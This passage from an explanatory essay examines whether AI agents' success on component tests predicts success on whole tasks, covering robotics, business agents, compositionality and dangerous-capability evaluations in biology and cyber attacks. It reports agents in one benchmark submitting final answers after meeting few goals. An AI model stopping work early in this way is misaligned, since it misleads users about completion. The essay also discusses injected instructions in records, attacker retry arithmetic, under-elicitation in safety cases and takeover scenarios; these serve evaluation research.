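| Door, then walk to object | 89 | 71 | 86 | 100 |
| Crouch under table, then sit | 80 | 73 | 85 | 60 |
| Crouch, walk to box, push it | 87 | 64 | 81 | 50 |

In simulation, each of the three chains had a lower success rate than the product of its parts' success rates. The real-world results add little, because the robot tried each chain only ten times. A robot with a true success rate of 86% would succeed on all ten tries in about a fifth of such experiments.

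Hu and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to the robot's position at the end of a step. Doors stood at different angles, so the robot came out of them facing different directions, sometimes with the next object outside its camera's view. It reached a named object in 98% of trials when that was the only task, but in 83% after going through a door. In three of the five failures of the crouch-and-push chain in real homes, the robot ended the crouch with its head turned away from the box and never brought the box into view.

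Bad starting positions left by earlier steps don't explain the whole shortfall. The robot got through the door in 91% of trials when that was the only task and in 85% when another task followed. No earlier step could have caused this drop, because the door came first. Some of the drop may be because the chains ran in 50 simulated homes and the single tasks in 100. If the door rate had stayed at 91%, the chain would have succeeded about 76% of the time, so most of the 18-point shortfall comes from the second step.

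The contrast with the web services is probably due to how much the state after a successful step varies. A renewed access token either works or doesn't, so the next step starts from much the same state after every success. A robot that gets through a door can end up in many different positions, and a pass mark for the door does not record which. Flight instructors who divide an approach into segments face the same limitation when each segment starts from a good position. Hu and colleagues suggest teaching the robot to turn and search for an object it cannot see, which would let it recover from a bad start.

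### What happens as the workload grows

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) increased the amount of work while keeping the kind of work the same. They built 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing, where later activities need the outputs of earlier ones. They measured each task's size by the number of tokens (word fragments) that a scripted solution exchanged with the simulated business. The table gives averages for five models.

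| Largest workload in band (tokens) | Local goals met (%) | Whole tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 90.4 | 75.5 |
| 128,000 | 80.0 | 55.7 |
| 256,000 | 71.0 | 43.7 |
| 512,000 | 57.5 | 33.6 |
| 1 million | 46.8 | 22.3 |

A local goal is one piece of the required work, such as a valid document or a scheduled repair. Liu and colleagues counted the goals an agent had met by the end of its run on the whole task, and did not test the agent on each goal separately. Their figures therefore can't be used to calculate the success rate expected if the goals were independent, but they show that agents meet a smaller share of the goals as the task gets larger.

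The agents often stopped too soon. At the largest workload, in 54% of the failed runs where the agent submitted a final answer, it had met less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of the permitted tool calls. At the smallest workload, the figure was 2.4%. A single-step test cannot reveal this weakness because it ends after that step.

Some failures resemble the interface faults that software testers find. In the social media setting, agents ran the scripts they were given and submitted the valid results unchanged, but the next operation rejected 3.4% of these submissions at the smallest workload and 16.5% at the largest. Most rejections concerned which past data the result relied on, or how heavily earlier campaigns had used the same audience. The scripts calculated correctly, but their inputs no longer suited the state of the business.

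An agent can also meet most local goals and still fail every whole task. In the finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 93.7% of local goals at the smallest workload and 85.8% at the largest, while its whole-task success fell from 66.7% to zero. Errors on separate goals could produce a similar drop even if the agent had no trouble combining the parts. An agent that met each of 20 goals independently 86% of the time would meet all of them in only about 5% of runs.

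Results at one task size also did not reliably predict results at another. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed more of the smallest tasks than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (78.6% against 74.8%) but far fewer of the largest (8.1% against 26.2%). An evaluator who had tested only the smallest tasks would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for the largest.

### Hazards one at a time and together

Tests of parts can also leave out the environment an agent works in. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added four kinds of everyday hazard to 618 tasks on simulated apps, such as email and payment services. They ran 16 models on each task with no hazards, with one, and with all that fitted the task.

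| Hazard in the task | Average pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5 |
| A contact asks for a change to something the user decided | 37.7 |
| Text in a record asks for an unrelated action | 62.8 |
| Text invites changes in an app the task does not need | 53.6 |
| A request fails without showing whether it took effect | 56.6 |
| All of them | 31.3 |

When Lia and Dipta tested the four hazards separately, the drops in pass rate summed to 67.3 points. With all four present, the pass rate fell by 38.2 points, to 31.3%. Adding the separate drops overstates the combined effect because several hazards can spoil the same task, and a task can fail only once. Multiplying the shares of passes that survive each hazard also overstates the effect, giving a rough prediction of a 21% pass rate.

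The separate tests also missed some kinds of failure. Of the failures that Lia and Dipta recorded when all the hazards were present, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching runs with a single hazard. They call this figure an upper bound because they could not always observe what happened in the underlying system. Chance probably inflates it as well. If a model makes a certain mistake in half its runs, whether or not the hazards are combined, any given single-hazard run has a 50% chance of not showing it.

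Models' performance without hazards was a weak guide to their performance with them. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the tasks without hazards and first with all the hazards present, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from joint third to eighth. Similarly, Space Fortress players' scores on the game alone did not predict who would cope best with extra tasks.

### Knowing both halves of an answer

In all these experiments the agents sometimes failed the parts. A stricter test of whether success on the parts carries over to the whole task counts only cases where the model passed every part. Press and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 with questions that join two facts. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of joined questions a model gets wrong among those where it answers correctly about each fact separately. For example, a model may correctly state that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the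 Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on newer models. It shrank from 72% in the smallest model of Meta's Llama 3 family to 39% in the largest, with no improvement over the last large increase in size. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that can reason at length before answering. The difference between two DeepSeek models was smaller, with a gap of 41% without such reasoning and 31% with it. Writing out the intermediate fact first would make the joined question easier, but Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that o4-mini is proprietary and they cannot isolate the cause of its improvement.

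Models that answer each part of a question correctly still sometimes get the combined question wrong. This gap was large for models that had to answer immediately, and it remained for models that could reason first. Across 18 kinds of question, the share of questions for which a small Llama model knew both facts did not correlate with the share for which it also answered the combined question correctly.

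A model doesn't always do a task through the steps an examiner would test. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of the intermediate answer inside the small Llama model when it answered correctly. When the question asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, they found clear traces of the English opposite. When it asked when a film's director was born, they found no sign of the director's name. Their method can miss information stored in other forms, but the result suggests that models sometimes go straight from question to answer.

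### Skills that models don't fully use

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used a better baseline than a product of success rates. They asked models to build towers from simulated blocks. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks without being told their heights. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%.

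The researchers first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only job. They then simulated the towers a model would build if it made errors of that size and always chose the blocks it judged tallest. Finally, they compared this prediction with the towers the model actually built:

share of capability used = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result predicted from the parts − random result)

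A score of 1 means the model did as well on the whole task as its results on the parts predicted, even if it did the whole task badly. Most models scored below 1 on tasks that involved measuring. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, so the mean of nine has a third of the error of a single one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers.

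A step's position in the task may also matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the final building step as well within a larger task as they did alone. GPT-4o built almost perfectly when building was its only task but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan.

Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness, meaning that the models did not apply abilities they had. They found that longer transcripts did not explain it. An encouraging instruction improved results but left them well short of the prediction. They also raise a less psychological explanation, that developers train models to be brief and finish quickly, which works against repeated measurement. The tasks were small, with at most five blocks. The researchers ran them in March and April 2025 on models that newer ones have since replaced, so the size of the effect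 may be different now. The method is still useful because it distinguishes a model that cannot do the parts from one that can but does them less carefully within a larger task.

### Do sub-skills compose?

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents. They found that agents that are competent at the sub-skills do not reliably succeed at the complete task, and that agents fail long tasks more often than a constant chance of failure at each step would imply.

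The first conclusion fits most of the evidence here. Even on the web services, where agents far exceeded the independence baseline, they passed 93% of single steps but 74% of the 20-step chains. The second conclusion conflicts with that experiment, because the failure rate rose much more slowly with chain length than a constant chance of failure per step predicts.

The review offers little support for the second conclusion. It relies partly on a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take a skilled person less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks longer than four hours. If "almost always" means 99%, a constant chance of failure per four minutes would predict 55% success at four hours, which is sixty times as long. That is far above the observed rate.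 If it means 96%, the prediction is 9%, which matches the data. The quoted figures are therefore too imprecise to establish whether success falls faster than a constant chance of failure would predict.

The review also cites a travel-planning test in which GPT-4 satisfied every requirement in 0.6% of its plans, though it met individual requirements far more often. Later systems with external checking programs reached about 65%. Albayaydh and colleagues describe their review as a narrative synthesis and did not recheck the figures they collected. They included papers that analysed errors, catalogued failures or questioned a test's validity, and excluded papers that reported only a score. These criteria suit a catalogue of failures, but they make the review a weak guide to how often agents succeed at combining their skills.

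Whether skills combine also depends on the harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees each time it produces an output. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, compared harnesses by training each one on short tasks and testing it on longer versions. In their preferred design, the long text stays in a file, and the model writes code that sends short pieces of the text to fresh copies of the model. After this system was trained only on short tasks, its scores on tasks 2 to 64 times as long closely followed its training scores, while the model without a harness improved less.

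Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that each copy of the model receives a familiar kind of input, however long the whole task is. In software-testing terms, the harness keeps each part's operational profile close to the one on which it already works. By contrast, the robot that came out of a doorway facing the wrong way had to start its next step from an unfamiliar position. The result has limits because these tasks, such as labelling thousands of entries in a list, divide easily into parts. But an evaluator who tests a model in a poor harness may underestimate what the same model could do in a better one.

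### Laboratory work, network attacks and AI research

For harmful or sensitive activities, researchers have a few results from tests of nearly the whole task, which they can compare with results from narrower tests.

In biology, language models did very well on written questions, but in one trial they did not raise the share of novices who completed a full sequence of laboratory tasks. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of questions about practical virology correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with the help of models of that generation or with the internet only. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the full sequence, against 6.6% in the internet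 group.

The models may still have helped. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Roughly four people in one group and five in the other finished the sequence, too few for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect. Detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% would take more than 300 people per group. The models also date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about later ones.

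In cyber security, whole-task results caught up quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's next model, Mythos Preview, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, the first model to do so. In later tests it succeeded in 6 of 10. With only ten runs each time, chance could explain the difference between 3 and 6 completions, but not the change from none by earlier models to several by Mythos Preview.

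The average number of steps completed was a poor predictor of whether a model would finish the task. If all the steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about one run in five. But no model had finished before Mythos Preview, which suggests that earlier runs got stuck at particular hard steps. Under the same assumptions, finishing 3 of 10 runs implies a 96% success rate per step and finishing 6 of 10 implies 98%, so a gain of two percentage points per step is enough to double the completion rate.

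AISI's narrow tests would not have predicted these numbers either. Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level exercises, each of which tests a single skill. At that rate, the chance of completing all 32 steps of the attack in a row would be about 1 in 20,000, so most steps must be much easier than an expert exercise, or the agent must be able to retry and find other routes. The simulated network also had no defenders, so even the complete attack was a simplified version of a real one.

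Research on AI itself is sensitive because it could speed up the development of more capable systems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. The sample is tiny, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the agents could write and run the experiments but did not produce research that specialists would accept.

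## From component results to harmful capability: the argument from precedent

Evaluators who test AI systems for harmful capability usually have component results and no whole-task result to compare them with. The components often come from unrelated tests as well. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such testing, describes existing results as specific to one developer, limited to one capability, or reported as separate measurements that nobody can combine into one profile. Skill training and software testing are fields where researchers have measured both parts and wholes, so it is natural to borrow their findings. The argument from these precedents has three premises:

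1. People who do well on the components of a task often do badly on the whole.
2. Software units that pass their own tests often fail when engineers join them.
3. Harmful courses of action resemble these tasks and programs in the respects that cause the gap.

Passing component tests is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can carry out a complete harmful course of action or enable a person to do so.

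The argument from precedent is an argument by analogy. A gap between part-task and whole-task performance in carrier landings is evidence about attacks on computer networks only if the same causes operate in both.

### What "weak evidence" means

A test result is strong evidence of a capability if systems with the capability nearly always get that result and systems without it rarely do. Suppose evaluators test 1,000 systems on the components of a harmful task, and 100 of those systems could do the whole task.

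| Component tests | Can do the whole | Cannot do the whole | Share that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| Fail | 5 | 450 | 1% |

Before the test, there was a 10% chance that a given system could do the whole task. A pass raises that chance only to 17%, because half of the incapable systems also pass. If only 90 of the 900 incapable systems passed, a pass would raise it to 51%. The precedents are evidence about the pass rate among incapable systems. They show that people and programs that can't do the whole task often pass tests of its parts, but they don't show how often this is true of AI systems.

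A failure moves the estimate further, from 10% to 1%. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, describes the same asymmetry in tests of biological knowledge, where a system that fails is probably safe but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A failure is this reassuring only if capable systems nearly always pass. If poor testing made 30 of the 100 capable systems fail, a failing system would have a 6% chance of being capable rather than 1%.

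### The premises about people and software

The premise about people is true of some tasks. Jennings and Chiles tested men on tasks alone and in combination. The men's speed on a task alone predicted their speed on it in combination very well for arithmetic, but hardly at all for noticing a shifted meter needle.

The premise about software is better supported, although accident reports can't show how often it holds. Component tests alone found four-fifths of the known faults in the TrainTicket booking system, but the share of faults that these tests miss understates the problem, because a single remaining fault can stop a program from working.

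Both premises are therefore true in a limited form, and both involve causes that can separate component results from whole-task performance: competition for attention, strategies that no component test measures, dependence between steps, unfamiliar inputs, and undocumented assumptions. The argument succeeds to the extent that these causes also operate in harmful courses of action.

### Where the resemblance holds

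In almost any long project, some steps depend on others. AstaBench is a set of scientific research tasks for AI agents, and a typical hard task runs from gathering data to writing a report. According to *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), an agent that can't load one required model may score zero on every measurement and comparison that relies on it. The best published agents completed only 3% of the hard tasks in full, although their average success per step reached about 70%. Compounding failures may explain most of this gap, since an agent with an independent 70% chance of success at each of eight steps would complete only 6% of tasks. By contrast, the agents that Wan and colleagues tested on web services did far better than the product of their step rates.

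The inputs a system receives in use can also differ from those in its test. Biology benchmarks consist largely of questions that experts wrote in technical language. Novices may not know which question to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. The clearest evidence comes from the laboratory trial with novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Participants with AI help submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those with only the internet, but they requested the right materials about equally often. In software terms, the benchmarks had tested the models on a different operational profile from novice use.

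Hong and colleagues also found that 40% of the people with AI help never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A test that gives a model well-posed questions does not measure how people use the model, whether using it more improves their results, or how helpful they find it compared with other sources.

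Component tests also rest on assumptions about who will use the result. A well-written plan is useful only to someone with the equipment, materials and manual skill to follow it. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, start from the view that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. In a small trial described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices wrote plans with help from one of two AI models, and graders checked each plan for 14 features it would need to succeed in a laboratory. Reflection, which developed Beam, acknowledges that the trial did not measure laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials.

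*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these missing pieces as rungs on a ladder. A state, a criminal group or a novice already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or equipment, and an AI system may add others. Harm becomes feasible when the ladder reaches a gate, whose height depends on the outcome and the actor. On this account, the same component result can matter a great deal for a trained specialist who lacks one rung and hardly at all for a novice who lacks ten.

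### Where the resemblance fails

Many harmful courses of action proceed in stages. In the Army's meta-analysis, when the parts of a task followed one another, practising them separately was on average no worse than practising the whole task. Working in sequence removes competition for attention as a cause of the gap between part-task and whole-task performance, but problems can still arise between stages, as with the robot that came through a door facing the wrong way. Unlike a pilot on final approach, an attacker working in stages has time to stop, inspect the result of one stage and correct it before beginning the next.

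The standard of success also differs. A shop whose software loses one order in ten has a serious problem, but an attacker who succeeds once in ten attempts may have achieved everything he wanted. If attempts are independent and he makes twenty, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Engineers mostly build systems that have to work every time, so their experience is a poor guide to whether something will work once. The difference matters most where attempts are easy to repeat. CSIS points out that cyber operations take place entirely online, while biological work needs materials and physical experiments.

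Finally, a person may do the joining. Software units can't notice that they disagree about the meaning of an empty value, but a person who copies one answer into the next question may notice that it makes no sense. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that evaluators should therefore measure people and AI together. They recommend at least three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. The main result is the uplift ratio:

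uplift ratio = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it)

In the laboratory trial, slightly fewer people completed the core sequence of tasks with AI help than without, giving a ratio of 0.79. The ratio is infinite when someone succeeds with AI and nobody succeeds without it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the system has created a new capability, but in small groups it can happen by chance. If 6.6% of people can do a task unaided, there is about a one in four chance that nobody in a control group of twenty can do it.

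The person who joins the steps may be an expert. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that many evaluations measure how much a system helps novices, which makes it hard to tell how close the system is to the higher danger levels that concern help to experts. An expert can spot a bad answer and has manual skills that a novice may lack, so a trial with novices may understate how much the same system helps an expert.

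### What another attempt is worth

Attackers can often try again, and this makes the largest numerical difference between their situation and a one-shot test. If a task has *n* steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacker can make up to *k* independent attempts at each step, the chance of completing the task is:

(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)ⁿ

If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, allowing a second attempt at each step raises the independence baseline from about 60% to about 98%. The table gives the chance, in per cent, of completing ten steps with more attempts and with less reliable systems.

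| Success per attempt | One attempt | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 98 | 99.9 | Over 99.9 |
| 80% | 11 | 66 | 92 | 99.7 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 6 | 26 | 73 |

The bottom row is the most surprising. A system that fails half its attempts at every component looks harmless, and it would finish one task in a thousand with one attempt per step, but almost three in four with five attempts per step.

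These figures hold only if attempts are independent, and often they are not. On 18 of Wan and colleagues' 226 tests of joined steps, all 19 models failed all five attempts, although a reference solution passed each test. Suppose that half of a system's 5% failure rate at each step comes from steps it can never do, and the other half from chance. A second attempt at each step then raises the ten-step success rate from 60% to 77%, but unlimited attempts raise it only to 78%.

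*StructureClaw* (2026), a test of AI agents on structural engineering, offers a simple way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. It runs every case three times and sorts the cases by whether the agent always, sometimes or never succeeds. Another attempt helps mainly with the cases where it sometimes succeeds. *StructureClaw* does not report how many cases the agent solved at least once, because that figure "would reward retrying". This makes sense for an engineering firm that will run the agent once, but an evaluator of harmful capability needs the figure because an attacker may have several tries.

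The attacker also has to notice that a step has failed. If the attacker detects only half of the failures in the ten-step task, a second attempt raises the success rate to 77% instead of 98%. A further attempt also has to be possible, but a failed one can use up materials, take weeks, or alert the people defending a network. In the laboratory trial, participants could attempt each task as often as they liked during the eight weeks, yet only about one in seventeen completed the core sequence. Repeated attempts help little if someone keeps making the same mistake or runs out of time.

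### Reading passes as proof of danger

One error is to conclude that a system is dangerous because it passes component tests. The laboratory trial shows how easily informed people overestimate the effect of AI help on a whole task. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. Both forecasts implied that AI help would more than double the completion rate, and both were far above the actual rates in both groups.

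CSIS compares this trial with an earlier study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol that people with only the internet had. (This is not the same as being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.) The large effect on writing is compatible with this trial's finding of no detectable effect on completing laboratory work, because writing a protocol is only one component of that work.

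The evidence from the trial is mixed, though. People with AI help got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Their pooled estimate is that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a substantial one, but it excludes the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about.

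Participants worked on separate tasks with supplied materials and did not carry one project from start to finish, so the trial did not test the whole task either. Joining the tasks would probably have lowered completion rates further in both groups, but nobody knows by how much.

The gap between component results and the harm inferred from them is widest for extinction scenarios. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides such scenarios into an initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance of recovery, and argues that evidence for one of these does not automatically support the others. It adds that blocking one essential step reduces the risk of that scenario but leaves other routes open, so a missing component is only partly reassuring.

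### Reading the gap as proof of safety

The opposite error is to assume that a system can't do a whole task because parts often fail to work together. The precedents show only that combining parts is difficult. In the spacecraft and software failures, the problem ended once engineers found a small fault.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system is safe because it fails tests of its ability to help with cyber attacks. The developer must cover at least the easiest ways the system could help someone cause harm. Performance on the test tasks must predict performance on real ones, and the pass mark must reflect how people of known skill do on the same tasks. The evaluators must also have got the best performance they could from the system, using good instructions, tools and further training.

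Goemans and colleagues list ways in which each of these could fail. Developers have an incentive to choose tasks that their system does badly on. Scores on separate groups of tasks may also not show how the abilities interact. Suppose a system can find a weakness in 40% of targets and exploit a weakness in 40%, and its developer regards anything below 50% as safe. The system could do both on 16% of targets if the two abilities were independent, but on 40% if it succeeded on the same targets each time. Goemans and colleagues recommend outside checks on the choice of tasks, and cautious thresholds where evaluators may have got less out of a system than attackers could.

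Scores can change quickly, too. Planned Obsolescence cites tests in which Google's security researchers raised success at finding one class of software flaw from 2% to 71% by using a newer model with better tools. The 2% was accurate for one model in one setup, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting failure a year later.

Reflection's report makes a version of the same error. Its trial compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, another AI model. The report says that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. Such a small, noisy sample doesn't support a conclusion in either direction, and comparing two models cannot by itself show that neither helps. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming safety from such a trial test whether the effect is below a limit set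 in advance. Reflection does treat the trial as only one piece of evidence.

### When the whole fails, which part is missing?

Even when a valid test shows that a system fails a whole task, it may not show which component the system lacks or whether someone could easily supply it. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this on simulated networks in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. They designed their main task to test whether agents can retain information and use it later. An agent had to find a particular value, carry out a series of other actions, and then use the value to finish.

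Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15. Nine of Flash's ten failed runs are no evidence about its ability to remember the value, because it never found the value in those runs.

The researchers suspected that Flash was using the wrong method to contact some of the services on the network. To test this, they gave it a short hint about which method each service used, and compared the results with runs where it got an equally long message with no useful content. They later repeated the same experiment on a newer model. The table gives results in per cent, from about 90 matched pairs of runs for each model.

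| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, neutral message | 66 | 99 |
| Found the value, hint | 95 | 79 |
| Finished, of all runs that found the value | 98 | 36 |
| Completed the whole task, neutral message | 64 | 44 |
| Completed the whole task, hint | 94 | 31 |

Most of the older model's failures came from one missing piece of knowledge. A person who had it could have raised the model's success rate from 64% to 94% with a single message, so an evaluator who looked only at failed runs would have underestimated what the model and that person could do together.

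The newer model almost always found the value without help and then usually failed at a later point, so the diagnosis made on its predecessor was wrong for it. The hint made it find the value less often. It also seemed to lower the rate of completing the whole task, though that difference could be due to chance. Shao and colleagues do not establish why the newer model failed later. It may have needed longer responses or more turns than the limits allowed, which were the same for both models.

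Some tests don't measure the ability in their title. Shao and colleagues designed another task to test whether agents would keep retrying a method after unclear results. In all 20 runs, the agents stopped using the method before a second unclear result could occur, so the task never tested this, although most runs succeeded.

### Precaution and its critics

Since component results settle so little, developers have to decide what to do while they remain uncertain. One position is that they should apply safeguards once they can no longer rule out a harmful capability from the results, even if they do not believe the system has it. In the invented example above, a system that passes has a 17% chance of being able to do the whole task. A safeguard that would prevent the harm is then worth applying if the harm is more than about six times the safeguard's cost. Vaccaro and colleagues apply similar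 reasoning to trial design, arguing that missing a dangerous system is worse than raising a false alarm, so trials should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters.

The weakness of this position is that it can make the test irrelevant. If the harm is a thousand times as large as the cost of the safeguard, the safeguard is worthwhile even for a system that fails the component tests and has a 1% chance of being capable. A component test helps with the decision only if passing and failing would lead to different actions. A developer who would apply the safeguard either way should say so and save the expense of the test.

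Critics argue that proxy tasks overstate the risk and cannot justify expensive measures. Hong and colleagues partly support this view, concluding that strong results on written tests may overestimate the effect of AI on physical laboratory work. Planned Obsolescence argues that passing a knowledge test is not enough to justify pausing development or locking down a model, which would hurt the developer and everyone who would have benefited from the model. It proposes a much more demanding trial in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI help and half with only the internet.

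The blog post warns that by 2025 or 2026 AI systems might match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on. It does not conclude that the systems are safe. The trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest of its kind, followed the proposal only in part, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the safeguard is specified. CSIS recommends that safeguards target the specific barrier that an AI system weakens, for example by restricting who can use a model with strong cyber skills. A component result can justify such a measure because it identifies the barrier, and the measure does little damage if the system turns out to be harmless. Pausing all development is far more disruptive, so it needs better evidence that the system can carry out the whole task, unless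 the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it is unacceptable. Critics and defenders of precaution disagree mostly about whether this exception applies, which no component test can settle.

### Questions to ask about a component result

Each of the following questions concerns a way in which parts and wholes come apart.

- What is the whole task, and who would carry it out? A result matters if it removes a barrier that this particular actor faces, so the answer for a novice may be wrong for an expert.
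- What did the evaluator supply at the start of each step? A clean file or a correct earlier result acts as a test double, and it can hide a fault in the hand-over.
- Can two successful attempts at a step leave things in different states? If they can, some of those states may be bad starting points for the next step, even though the pass mark treats them as equal.
- Do the test questions resemble what users would actually type? A success rate holds only for the mix of inputs that produced it.
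- Does the system fail on the same items every time? Repeated attempts remove chance failures and leave consistent ones in place.
- Would anyone notice a failed step, and what would another attempt cost? Retries need a visible failure, more time or materials, and defenders who have not reacted.
- Would one success be enough? If so, the evaluator should look at the best of several runs as well as the average.
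- If the system failed a test of the whole, did it reach the step that the test was meant to measure? A failure before that point is no evidence about the step, and a user might supply the missing piece with one hint.
- How have other systems with similar component scores done on the whole? Without such a comparison, nobody knows how often an incapable system passes, which is the number that determines how much a pass is worth.
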